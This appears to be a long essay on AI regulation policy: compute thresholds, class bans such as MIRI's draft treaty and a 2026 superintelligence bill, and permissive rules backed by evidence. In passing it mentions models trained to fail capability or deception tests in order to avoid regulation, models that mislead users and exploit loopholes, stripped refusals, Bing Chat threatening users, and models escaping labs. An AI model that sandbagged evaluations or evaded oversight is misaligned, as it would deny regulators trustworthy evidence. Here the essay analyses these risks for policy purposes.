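Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, was already six times over this line but still far below every general threshold. Many other biology models were within a factor of ten of the special line. Hooker saw no sign that the models above it were clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, so the line may have been too low.

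The special threshold was also easy to avoid, because it applied only if most of the training data was biological, and a developer could keep that share below half. Galactica-120B and a version of Llama trained on protein data could work with biological sequences, but the threshold probably would not have applied to them for this reason.

A separate threshold for each field would require regulators to know how ability and danger grow with compute in that field, and they know little about this even for language models. A single threshold is biased against multilingual models. A model that covers many languages needs more compute than an English-only model to do equally well in each language, so it may exceed the threshold without being more dangerous.

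Models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ in how dangerous they are. Hooker gives the example of two such models, only one of which has learned to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a real case, since they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Any rule based only on training compute would have to treat them alike.

This is a strong objection to using compute to decide which models people may have, but a much weaker objection to using it to decide which models to examine. If the underlying model is capable enough to be dangerous, a regulator has good reason to examine both versions and check whether the safeguards hold. The difference between the versions matters even less for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

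### Hooker's critique and the veto of SB 1047

Hooker wrote her essay while she led the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models. She concludes that compute thresholds as governments have written them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

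These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability. They are weaker evidence against training compute as a measure, because small models can be trained on more data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama-3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The less capable model still used more compute, as Hooker's argument requires. However, both models are below the EU's threshold, so they do not show that the threshold separates models badly.

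Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. A legislature needs to know when a dangerous ability will appear, and scaling laws don't forecast that. Researchers have forecast some abilities fairly well, such as writing code, but others have improved erratically. Studies of scaling often rely on fewer than a hundred models, and their forecasts are worst over long extrapolations, which a threshold meant to last for years requires. She therefore objects that governments chose the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 without giving a scientific reason for either.

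She recommends a threshold that moves automatically. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for the risks regulators worry about. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers, makes similar recommendations.

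Covering a fixed percentage of new models would keep the regulator's workload steady, but the share that is dangerous may change. If a discovery made half of the new models dangerous, a rule that covered the top tenth would miss most of them. In a year when none was dangerous, the regulator would still examine the top tenth. The index would also depend on the tests whose unreliability led legislators to choose compute, although errors matter less when a score only decides whether to look more closely at a model.

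California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised some of the same objections when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm if their models used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

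So Newsom was worried that a size threshold would miss dangerous small models and catch safe large ones. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what systems can do. But he did not say how a regulator should find the dangerous small models, and in 2024 there was no reliable way to do so.

A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold. His decisions are more consistent than they seem, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that errors matter much less for duties of this kind. Wrongly including a harmless model gives its developer some unnecessary paperwork, whereas the same error in a rule about who may release a model deprives people of something useful. This answers the objection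 about false positives, but SB 53 still misses dangerous small models, as SB 1047 would have.

### Why regulators still start with size

The best defence of compute thresholds is that new abilities usually appear first in very large models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the AI news publication Transformer a month after the veto, makes this argument about dangers that no model yet poses but a future one might. Companies were betting on scale, so a regulator watching the largest models would probably see such a danger early. Even the article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, which explains many of the thresholds' weaknesses, predicts that frontier abilities will keep arising "at the top of compute spend".

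This claim is easier to defend than the claim that bigger models are always more capable. GPT-5 is an exception to the second claim because it was probably smaller than GPT-4.5. It is hardly an exception to the first, since it was still very large and almost certainly above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Whether it was above the American threshold of 10^26 is harder to tell from outside. A size threshold can work as a filter even if size doesn't reliably track capability among the largest models, as long as the threshold is well below them. This favours 10^25 over 10^26.

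Compute thresholds also spare small developers the cost of testing. Without a threshold, a regulator that wanted to test for dangerous abilities would have to test every new model or find another way to choose among them. According to Transformer, testing every model would mean thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford these evaluations.

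The proposed substitutes also have weaknesses. The number of users matters for some harms, but nobody knows it before release. According to Transformer, money spent on training tracks ability less closely than compute does. Benchmark scores are closer to what a regulator wants to know, but they exist only after training. Heim and Koessler add that a developer might change a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing the model much. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could train its model to do badly on the test.

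An earlier draft of SB 1047 tried to combine the two measures. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This threshold would not have become outdated as algorithms improved, because it referred to a fixed level of performance. But developers and regulators would have had to agree on which benchmarks to use and how a 2024 model of that size would have scored on them. The legislature removed the clause before it passed the bill.

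*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* concludes that thresholds based on compute or cost may be the only workable proxy until government agencies can evaluate risks well. That is a reasonable defence of thresholds as a temporary filter, but it means their value depends on how quickly abilities spread to models they don't cover.

### When open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models have often matched the best closed models after a delay. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable reasoning model, R1, the following January. Epoch AI cites this as a case where a developer seemed to catch up within months while using less training compute. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released in September 2025, used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That is well under half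 of the EU's threshold, yet the model had one of the highest benchmark scores in the study.

Suppose a closed model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is the first to have some dangerous ability, and an open-weight developer matches it nine months later. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the second model takes about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the EU's threshold. If it falls sixfold a year, the second model takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and if sixtyfold, about 1.4 × 10^24, both of which are below the EU's threshold. The first model and all three versions of the second are below the American threshold.

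The EU's filter catches the first model, which its developer can still withdraw, but may miss the second, which nobody can recall. H is therefore probably largest for the kind of model the filter is more likely to miss.

The delay is still useful. If the regulator finds the dangerous ability in the closed model, it has some months to lower the threshold, and hospitals have time to repair their networks. But the EU's procedure for lowering the threshold may take longer than the delay, and the American House bill would not allow the threshold to be lowered at all. Somebody also has to recognise the danger in the closed model, which current tests can't guarantee. For a specialised biology model, there may be no warning at all, since its abilities need not appear in a large general-purpose model first.

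### Banning the twenty largest models

The example of a hundred models, three of them dangerous, shows how much depends on where the dangerous ones are. Suppose a regulator has no test and bans the 20 largest. If two of the three dangerous models are among them, the ban blocks 18 safe models and misses one dangerous one, so it costs

18B + H.

Permitting everything leads to a loss of 3H, so the size ban is better when H is above 9B. Banning everything leads to a loss of 97B, so the size ban is better when H is below 79B. Between those values, the size ban is better than either blanket rule, even though it misses a third of the dangerous models.

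| Dangerous models among the 20 largest | Cost of banning those 20 | When this beats both blanket rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17B | H above 5.7B |
| 2 | 18B + H | H between 9B and 79B |
| 1 | 19B + 2H | H between 19B and 39B |
| 0.6 (the average if size is irrelevant) | 19.4B + 2.4H | Never |
| 0 | 20B + 3H | Never |

If size were unrelated to danger, the 20 largest models would include 0.6 dangerous ones on average, and banning them would be no better than banning 20 models at random. A random ban can't beat both blanket rules, because its expected loss is a weighted average of theirs. The size-based ban is therefore worth considering only if size tracks danger better than chance, though it doesn't have to track it closely.

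The imperfect test from the earlier example is always better than a size ban that misses one dangerous model. When the regulator applies the test to all hundred models, the loss is 9.7B + 0.6H, which is less than the ban's 18B + H whatever the value of H. If all three dangerous models are among the 20 largest, the ban becomes better than the test once H exceeds about 12B.

Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world, and the right row can change. Suppose H is 50B and the regulator starts with two of the three dangerous models above its line. The size ban then causes a loss of 68B, compared with 97B for banning everything and 150B for permitting everything. If better algorithms later allow one of the dangerous abilities to appear in a model below the line instead of one above it, the loss from the size ban rises to 119B. The regulator would then do better to ban all hundred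 models, unless it could find a new line that separated dangerous models from safe ones more accurately.

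## Banning a whole class of models

A class ban prohibits every model that has a given feature, whether or not the model is dangerous. Under the break-even formula, this can be the best policy when the possible harm is very large and no test separates dangerous models from safe ones well enough. The choice of feature determines how many safe models the ban blocks and how early it takes effect.

### Three ways to define the class

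The simplest way to define a banned class is by size. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. An inspector can apply such a cap before training begins, but a cap set cautiously low will block many harmless models.

A ban can instead cover precursor capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers without human help. This definition is more directly related to the danger, but nobody can apply it until there is a model to test.

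The most ambitious proposals would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), usually defined as AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work. Some proposals instead define it by its outcome, as AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a law based on this definition would fail because regulators have to act before the harm happens.

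A law banning any AI system that kills a million people would take effect too late. A newly trained model would be legal because it hadn't killed anyone, and it would stay legal when the company connected it to the internet. It would become illegal only after the deaths the law was meant to prevent, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to enforce the law. Banning any system that *could* kill a million people would let an inspector act before anyone died. But the inspector would have to decide whether a given model could do so, and no current test can rule it out.

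The lawyer recommends defining banned precursors as precisely as nuclear agreements define dangerous materials, with thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The lawyer suggests autonomous replication and systematic deception, among others, but only as illustrations. Anyone who built a system with the banned precursors would be liable, regardless of intent. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can weigh plutonium, whereas a model that fails a replication test may still succeed with better prompting. A model that passes the test already exists, so someone may steal it.

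The lawyer also warns that companies would develop right up to a compute cap, as multinationals do with the line between tax avoidance and tax evasion. But a company that does this has at least used less computation, while one that trains its model to fail a deception test may have made the model more dangerous.

The definitions treat Kestrel quite differently if, as in the earlier example, its developer used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train it.

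| Banned class | When the ban can first apply | What the inspector has to establish | Is Kestrel in the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Before training | The number of operations | Yes |
| Able to break into half of a set of practice networks | After training | The best result anyone could get from the model | Not on its score of 4 out of 10, but possibly with better prompting |
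| Could destroy humanity | After training, if anyone can tell | Whether such a plan would succeed | Almost certainly not, though no test can prove it |
| Has caused a catastrophe | After the harm | What happened | Not until it is too late |

*4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, by the campaign group PauseAI, sorts rules into four levels by the stage at which they apply. The first level covers how people use models, and the second covers their release, for example by banning the release of models with dangerous capabilities. Neither stops dangerous models from leaking or escaping from a laboratory. At the third level, a government sets a ceiling on training compute or demands proof of safety before it permits training. The fourth restricts the sale of AI chips and the publication of new training designs. PauseAI considers only the last two reliable against the risk of extinction. It ranks the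 levels by how much danger they prevent, but the higher levels probably also affect more harmless activities. For example, a restriction on chips might affect a hospital that a ban on criminal uses would hardly affect.

### A draft treaty in detail

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries would initially form the coalition's Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections.

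The draft treaty defines ASI by outcome, as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It avoids the problem of the April inspector by having the parties assume that anyone who trains a model above the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build ASI. In practice, inspectors would therefore enforce a compute cap.

Developers could freely train models with up to 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to hand over their code, give inspectors access to their data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could examine the model during training and stop the run if its abilities or behaviour looked worrying. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with exemptions for purposes such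 as medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, is enough by the usual formula to train a model with about 11 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of such a run at around a million dollars. Today's frontier models are far above the cap, though MIRI does not think they are dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI accepts these false positives to leave a margin for algorithmic progress before a treaty takes effect.

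Governments would enforce the cap by moving every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would monitor how the larger clusters were used, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Factories that made AI chips would have to accept monitoring or stop production.

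The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, or makes AI chips more efficient. The ban on the most sensitive research would extend to funding, teaching and publishing it. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But they concede that a few researchers working on a new approach to AI with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

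If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. But the whole Executive Council would have to agree to a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would have to rely partly on its own intelligence agencies to catch the other breaking the rules.

The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build ASI, the remaining members could still attack its facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether, which might take decades, but leave the details open. The conditions include an established consensus on how to make ASI safe, a research field with a record of solving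 such problems over several years, and strong controls on misuse.

### The 2025 statement and the 2026 American bill

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a Statement on Superintelligence, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the full text is a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely. The sentence doesn't define superintelligence or specify who would decide whether scientists agreed. This vagueness probably made it easier for people with very different politics to sign, but a legislature would have to settle both points.

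Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to ban a whole class of models in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the training, modification and release of new systems that use at least 10^25 operations. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold each year, and the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison.

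The definition of superintelligence is still unsettled. Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to The Standard, the AI would have to *surpass* people in *most* fields. A prosecutor might argue that a current model meets the first definition, but would find it much harder to prove that it meets the second. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, which raises the problem of the April inspector again. The bill avoids this problem for a time, because officials could enforce the pause by counting operations.

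Neither chamber has passed the bill. The Trump administration has ruled out compulsory licensing before release, but Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### Why the burden of proof might fall on developers

Tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and nobody can predict how much computation would produce a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Supporters of a ban therefore argue that those who want to train such models should first have to show that it is safe, because a government can relax a ban that proves too strict, but nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake.

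Not knowing whether a class of models is dangerous isn't enough to justify a ban, because nobody can prove that any new technology is completely safe. Advocates also need a reason to expect danger. Scher and colleagues point out that companies are openly trying to build AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, and that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have not even solved easier problems, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's refusals. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

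At a 10% chance, a ban is better under the break-even formula if H is more than nine times B. But the survey measured only opinions, and those were about a future AI that outperforms everyone. The chance that the next model above 10^24 FLOP will destroy humanity must be far lower, since many models above that size already exist and have not done so.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop now instead of waiting for clearer signs, mainly because those signs may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Waiting also allows chips to spread and governments to build secret data centres. A worried company can't solve the problem by stopping alone, because its competitors would carry on. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he joined the race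 partly because it would happen without him.

This is a strong argument for anyone who thinks further scaling is likely to lead to uncontrollable AI. But the comparison with fog assumes the driver already knows there is a cliff, and many opponents doubt that there is one. It also ignores other countries. If they continue scaling, a ban may let a less careful developer reach uncontrollable AI first.

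### Caps that have to keep falling

The economist Robin Hanson argues that the scope of such regulation would keep growing. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has recently fallen about tenfold a year. To control the same level of ability, regulators would have to cover more companies and countries every year, and eventually ordinary computers. He also argues that no natural line separates AI from other software, so an agency might end up regulating most software and hardware.

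Scher and colleagues largely agree about the trend. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100 chips, the limit would reach a single chip after two and a half years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that one H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers, so the limit would reach a typical home computer after about four years. At Hanson's tenfold rate, that would take about two years. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

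Their treaty restricts research to stop the algorithms from improving. If this worked, the cap could stay where it was. This is the best reply to Hanson, but it also partly confirms his prediction, since a rule about large training runs has already expanded to cover what people may study, teach and publish. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude things like spellcheckers. The limit on chip clusters is clearer for inspectors, but it is useful only as long as dangerous models need many chips.

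### Who would gain from a ban

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes the best-known case that safety rules would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, wrote it in reply to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is. He therefore expects regulators who insist on safety to let the public use only restricted services such as ChatGPT, while a few companies keep the full models. Those companies could then use their models to build better ones, which would increase their lead. He also predicts that people who want power will try to steal the models or get senior positions at the companies and agencies that control them.

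The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tells similar stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In one, a small group cannot get permission for a harmless safety experiment, while large AI companies and arms manufacturers get theirs easily because of their long-standing relationships with the government. In another, a law forbids training large models without a licence. Useful open-weight models disappear, and three AI companies eventually make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States.

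These objections apply mainly to licences, because a cap without exceptions would also stop the largest companies from training stronger models. Scher and colleagues argue that continuing AI development carries a greater risk of concentrating power. They suggest that perhaps one to ten people might control the first superintelligence, though that forecast is as speculative as Howard's.

Even so, their treaty would not treat everyone equally. A company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty could keep selling access to it, while a newcomer could not train a rival above 10^24. The newcomer could use published weights, but improve them only within the limit on further training. Inspectors would also approve medium-sized runs one by one, and the head of the technical body could grant exemptions for larger ones, so companies with good connections would still have an advantage.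 Removing the exemptions would reduce this advantage but would also block more useful models, including medical ones.

Howard also thinks that compute limits are impossible to enforce, because people can train a model together by connecting their computers over the internet. Based on MIRI's comparison of chips, roughly 350 to 1,200 home computers running at full speed could perform 10^24 operations in a hundred days. The real number would be far higher, because slow connections would waste much of that capacity. Reaching a cap of 10^26 would take a hundred times as many computers, so a cautious cap is easier to evade this way than a permissive one. The treaty would forbid such networks and research into better ways of running them, but inspectors would still have to find them.

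Howard would regulate harmful uses rather than development, and would let everyone have powerful models so that defenders can find and repair weaknesses. He argues that developing a model harms nobody until someone uses it. But developers have to run a model to test it, and thieves can take its weights before any release. Scher and colleagues reply to the argument about defence that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper than any protection against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the stronger tools for a time.

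### Development that moves elsewhere

In another of 1a3orn's stories, the United States bans advanced AI after a frightening film. Researchers move to India and Australia, and China continues its own work. Within one to four years, the world has equally powerful AI, but in countries that care less about safety.

Scher and colleagues accept the basic point. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide treaty, and expect American and Chinese pressure to bring in most other countries. The Sanders and Casar bill is more open to the objection. It would make international agreements and export controls a goal of American policy, but its domestic pause would not depend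 on them.

If displacement to foreign developers means that a national ban prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, H has to be ten times as large to justify the ban. The treaty would face a less severe version of this problem. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues cite these cases and believe that, with ASI, a single failure would be enough for catastrophe.

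A ban can also shift a company's effort from one safety problem to another. 1a3orn imagines a safety researcher who suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to work instead on the model's difficulty in recognising tattooed faces, because the regulator requires a fix before release. This could easily happen under the safety reviews that Sanders and Casar propose. It is less of a problem under a simple compute cap, which a company can obey without making its safety staff satisfy a checklist.

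### How long a ban might last, and what it would cost

Hanson objects to calling such restrictions a pause, because he sees little sign that researchers will soon learn to control powerful AI. Restrictions that stay in place as long as regulators are worried could last a very long time. He also argues that people usually learn to control things by working with examples, so preventing powerful AI from existing would slow the research needed to end the ban.

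The best reply is that researchers could still study existing models, which already mislead users and exploit loopholes. The treaty would also allow exemptions for safety evaluations. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in far more advanced systems, where a failure might be fatal. If they are right, experiments on those systems would be too dangerous, and research on weaker ones may never produce enough evidence to lift the ban.

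The rules for ending a ban could also prolong it. Members would review the treaty every three years, but changing it would require the agreement of the whole Executive Council. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the restrictions in place after the other had decided they were unnecessary. Under the House bill, a president might be able to extend the pause just by leaving posts in the new department empty.

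The evidence for these drawbacks is uneven. Researchers have measured the fall in compute requirements, though their estimates vary widely. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, which gives some idea of how many developers a cap would affect. The arguments about concentration rest mostly on analogy. 1a3orn describes the stories as archetypes, not predictions, and supports them with examples such as an American environmental law that has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but few for similar renewable projects.

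The largest loss from a ban may be the benefits of the models it prevents, and any estimate of these is conjecture. The illustrative growth rates in Acemoglu and Lensman's model give a rough sense of scale. If further progress in AI would have added 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, a 20-year ban would leave the economy about 11% smaller than it would have been without the ban. With 1.8 points, it would be about 30% smaller. Both figures assume that the ban prevents all of the extra growth, so they overstate the loss if people are still finding new uses for existing models.

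## Permitting models until danger is shown

Under a permissive rule, developers may build and release a model unless somebody has shown that it is dangerous. Many ordinary products reach the market this way. A company can sell a new kitchen knife or accounting program without asking permission, but may have to pay damages or withdraw the product if it harms people.

Supporters of such a rule for AI accept that developers will release some dangerous models, but they expect people to notice and correct the harm before it becomes large. For Kestrel, that process would have five steps, and each works only under a certain condition.

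| Step | What happens with Kestrel | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Hospitals and other customers start using it | Early harm is small enough to tolerate |
| Monitoring | The developer searches its logs for signs of attacks | The harm is visible |
| Incident reports | The developer or a victim tells the regulator what happened | Somebody can trace the harm to Kestrel |
| Liability | The developer pays for a hospital's losses | Money can make good the harm, and the developer has enough of it |
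| Correction | The developer adds safeguards or withdraws the model | Withdrawal ends the harm |

Where these conditions hold, the regulator doesn't have to predict which models are dangerous. In the example of a hundred models, permitting them all led to a loss of 3H because each of the three dangerous ones did its full damage. If correction stops each of them after a tenth of that damage, the loss falls to 0.3H. A total ban, which leads to a loss of 97B, is then better only if H exceeds about 323B, instead of about 32B.

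### The case for demanding strong evidence first

In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, seventeen academics made a general case against legislating too early in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence of the risks, because a major law that misunderstands them may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, such as how much more an attacker can do with a model than with a search engine.

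They did not define "highly committal". A ban would surely qualify, but a public register of models would not, since they suggested one. They also proposed an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of misuse after release. Finally, they wanted a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a specific dangerous ability, with policy responses. People who disagree about which developments will happen could then agree on how to respond if they do.

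In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan, who was one of the seventeen, and Kapoor argue in more detail against basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Car insurers can justify a probability with records of similar accidents, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. Extinction by AI has no similar events or adequate theory to draw on, so forecasters must rely on their own judgement. In a tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

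A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare disasters can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. If the real chance of some disaster is one in a million, this forecaster overstates it by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to reliably distinguish this forecaster from a perfect one.

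Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of estimates of extinction risk. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They add that it owes a particularly good explanation to those who would lose most, such as users of open-weight models. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

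Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the estimates is convincing, but it doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a halt to AI development would remove the whole risk. By the break-even formula, if the probability of extinction is 3%, a halt is justified when extinction is more than 32 times as bad as losing the benefits of AI. If the probability is 0.38%, extinction must be more than about 260 times as bad. Hardly anyone who compares the two outcomes would put the ratio between 32 and 260, so the forecasters' disagreement makes little difference to the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this argument is Pascal's wager, in which a large enough stake outweighs any doubt about the odds.

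Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk, but a reader who commented on the essay pointed out that they can't be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their case therefore depends on the political principle that those who want to limit freedom must justify doing so, which no forecast can confirm or refute. Their argument also applies mainly to extinction. Estimating how often criminals might use Kestrel against hospitals is a more ordinary problem, because there are records of many earlier attacks on hospitals.

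Policymakers can also reason about uncertainty without a single probability, for example by using the minimax-regret rule. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best available evidence on catastrophe, but recommends using such methods as well.

### Evidence that the regulated companies hold

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulators who wait for evidence will get a biased selection of it, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from the failure.

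Another reason is that a system can work well for a long time before its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights and broke up on the tenth. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

Casper and his co-authors also recall that tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They note that five of the seventeen academics, including a vice-president at Meta, had not listed their ties to companies. This is a good reason to check the academics' argument carefully, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

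Their main proposal depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by forbidding a release. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report an accident. A lack of scientific evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they produce that evidence. The three researchers list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers.

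Documentation is especially important under a permissive rule. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a victim's lawyer could use the documents in court. Relying on liability alone therefore discourages companies from keeping the records needed for monitoring. If the law requires these records, companies can no longer legally choose not to keep them.

Critics might say that reporting duties are the first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and his co-authors answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers that it was necessary. They also expect the burden to be light, since the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily.

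The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests, and they now disagree mostly about bans, licences and limits on release. The seventeen academics also wanted more transparency. In Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy*, Bommasani explains a later paper on how policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it does not stop governments from acting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts modelling and simulation as evidence, as well as harm that has already occurred.

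### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, arises because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They recommend no particular policy.

Evidence can be scarce even when harm is already happening. Bengio and colleagues find ample proof that people use AI for scams and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Companies have also acted without proof of danger. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was a much milder measure than withholding the models.

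Waiting works only if the warning comes early enough for the government to respond, but the most convincing evidence of a catastrophic danger would be the catastrophe itself. Legislation might also take 24 months after a dangerous ability appears, according to a Transformer article on evidence-based policy. If open-weight developers match the first such model after nine months, as in the earlier example, the law would come 15 months after the weights become public.

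Transformer proposes agreeing in advance on "if-then commitments", under which a specified ability triggers specified precautions. This closely resembles the academics' blueprint, and it imposes little burden if the ability never appears. But the trigger is usually a test result, so if the test misses the ability, the precautions never start.

### Attacks that began during tests

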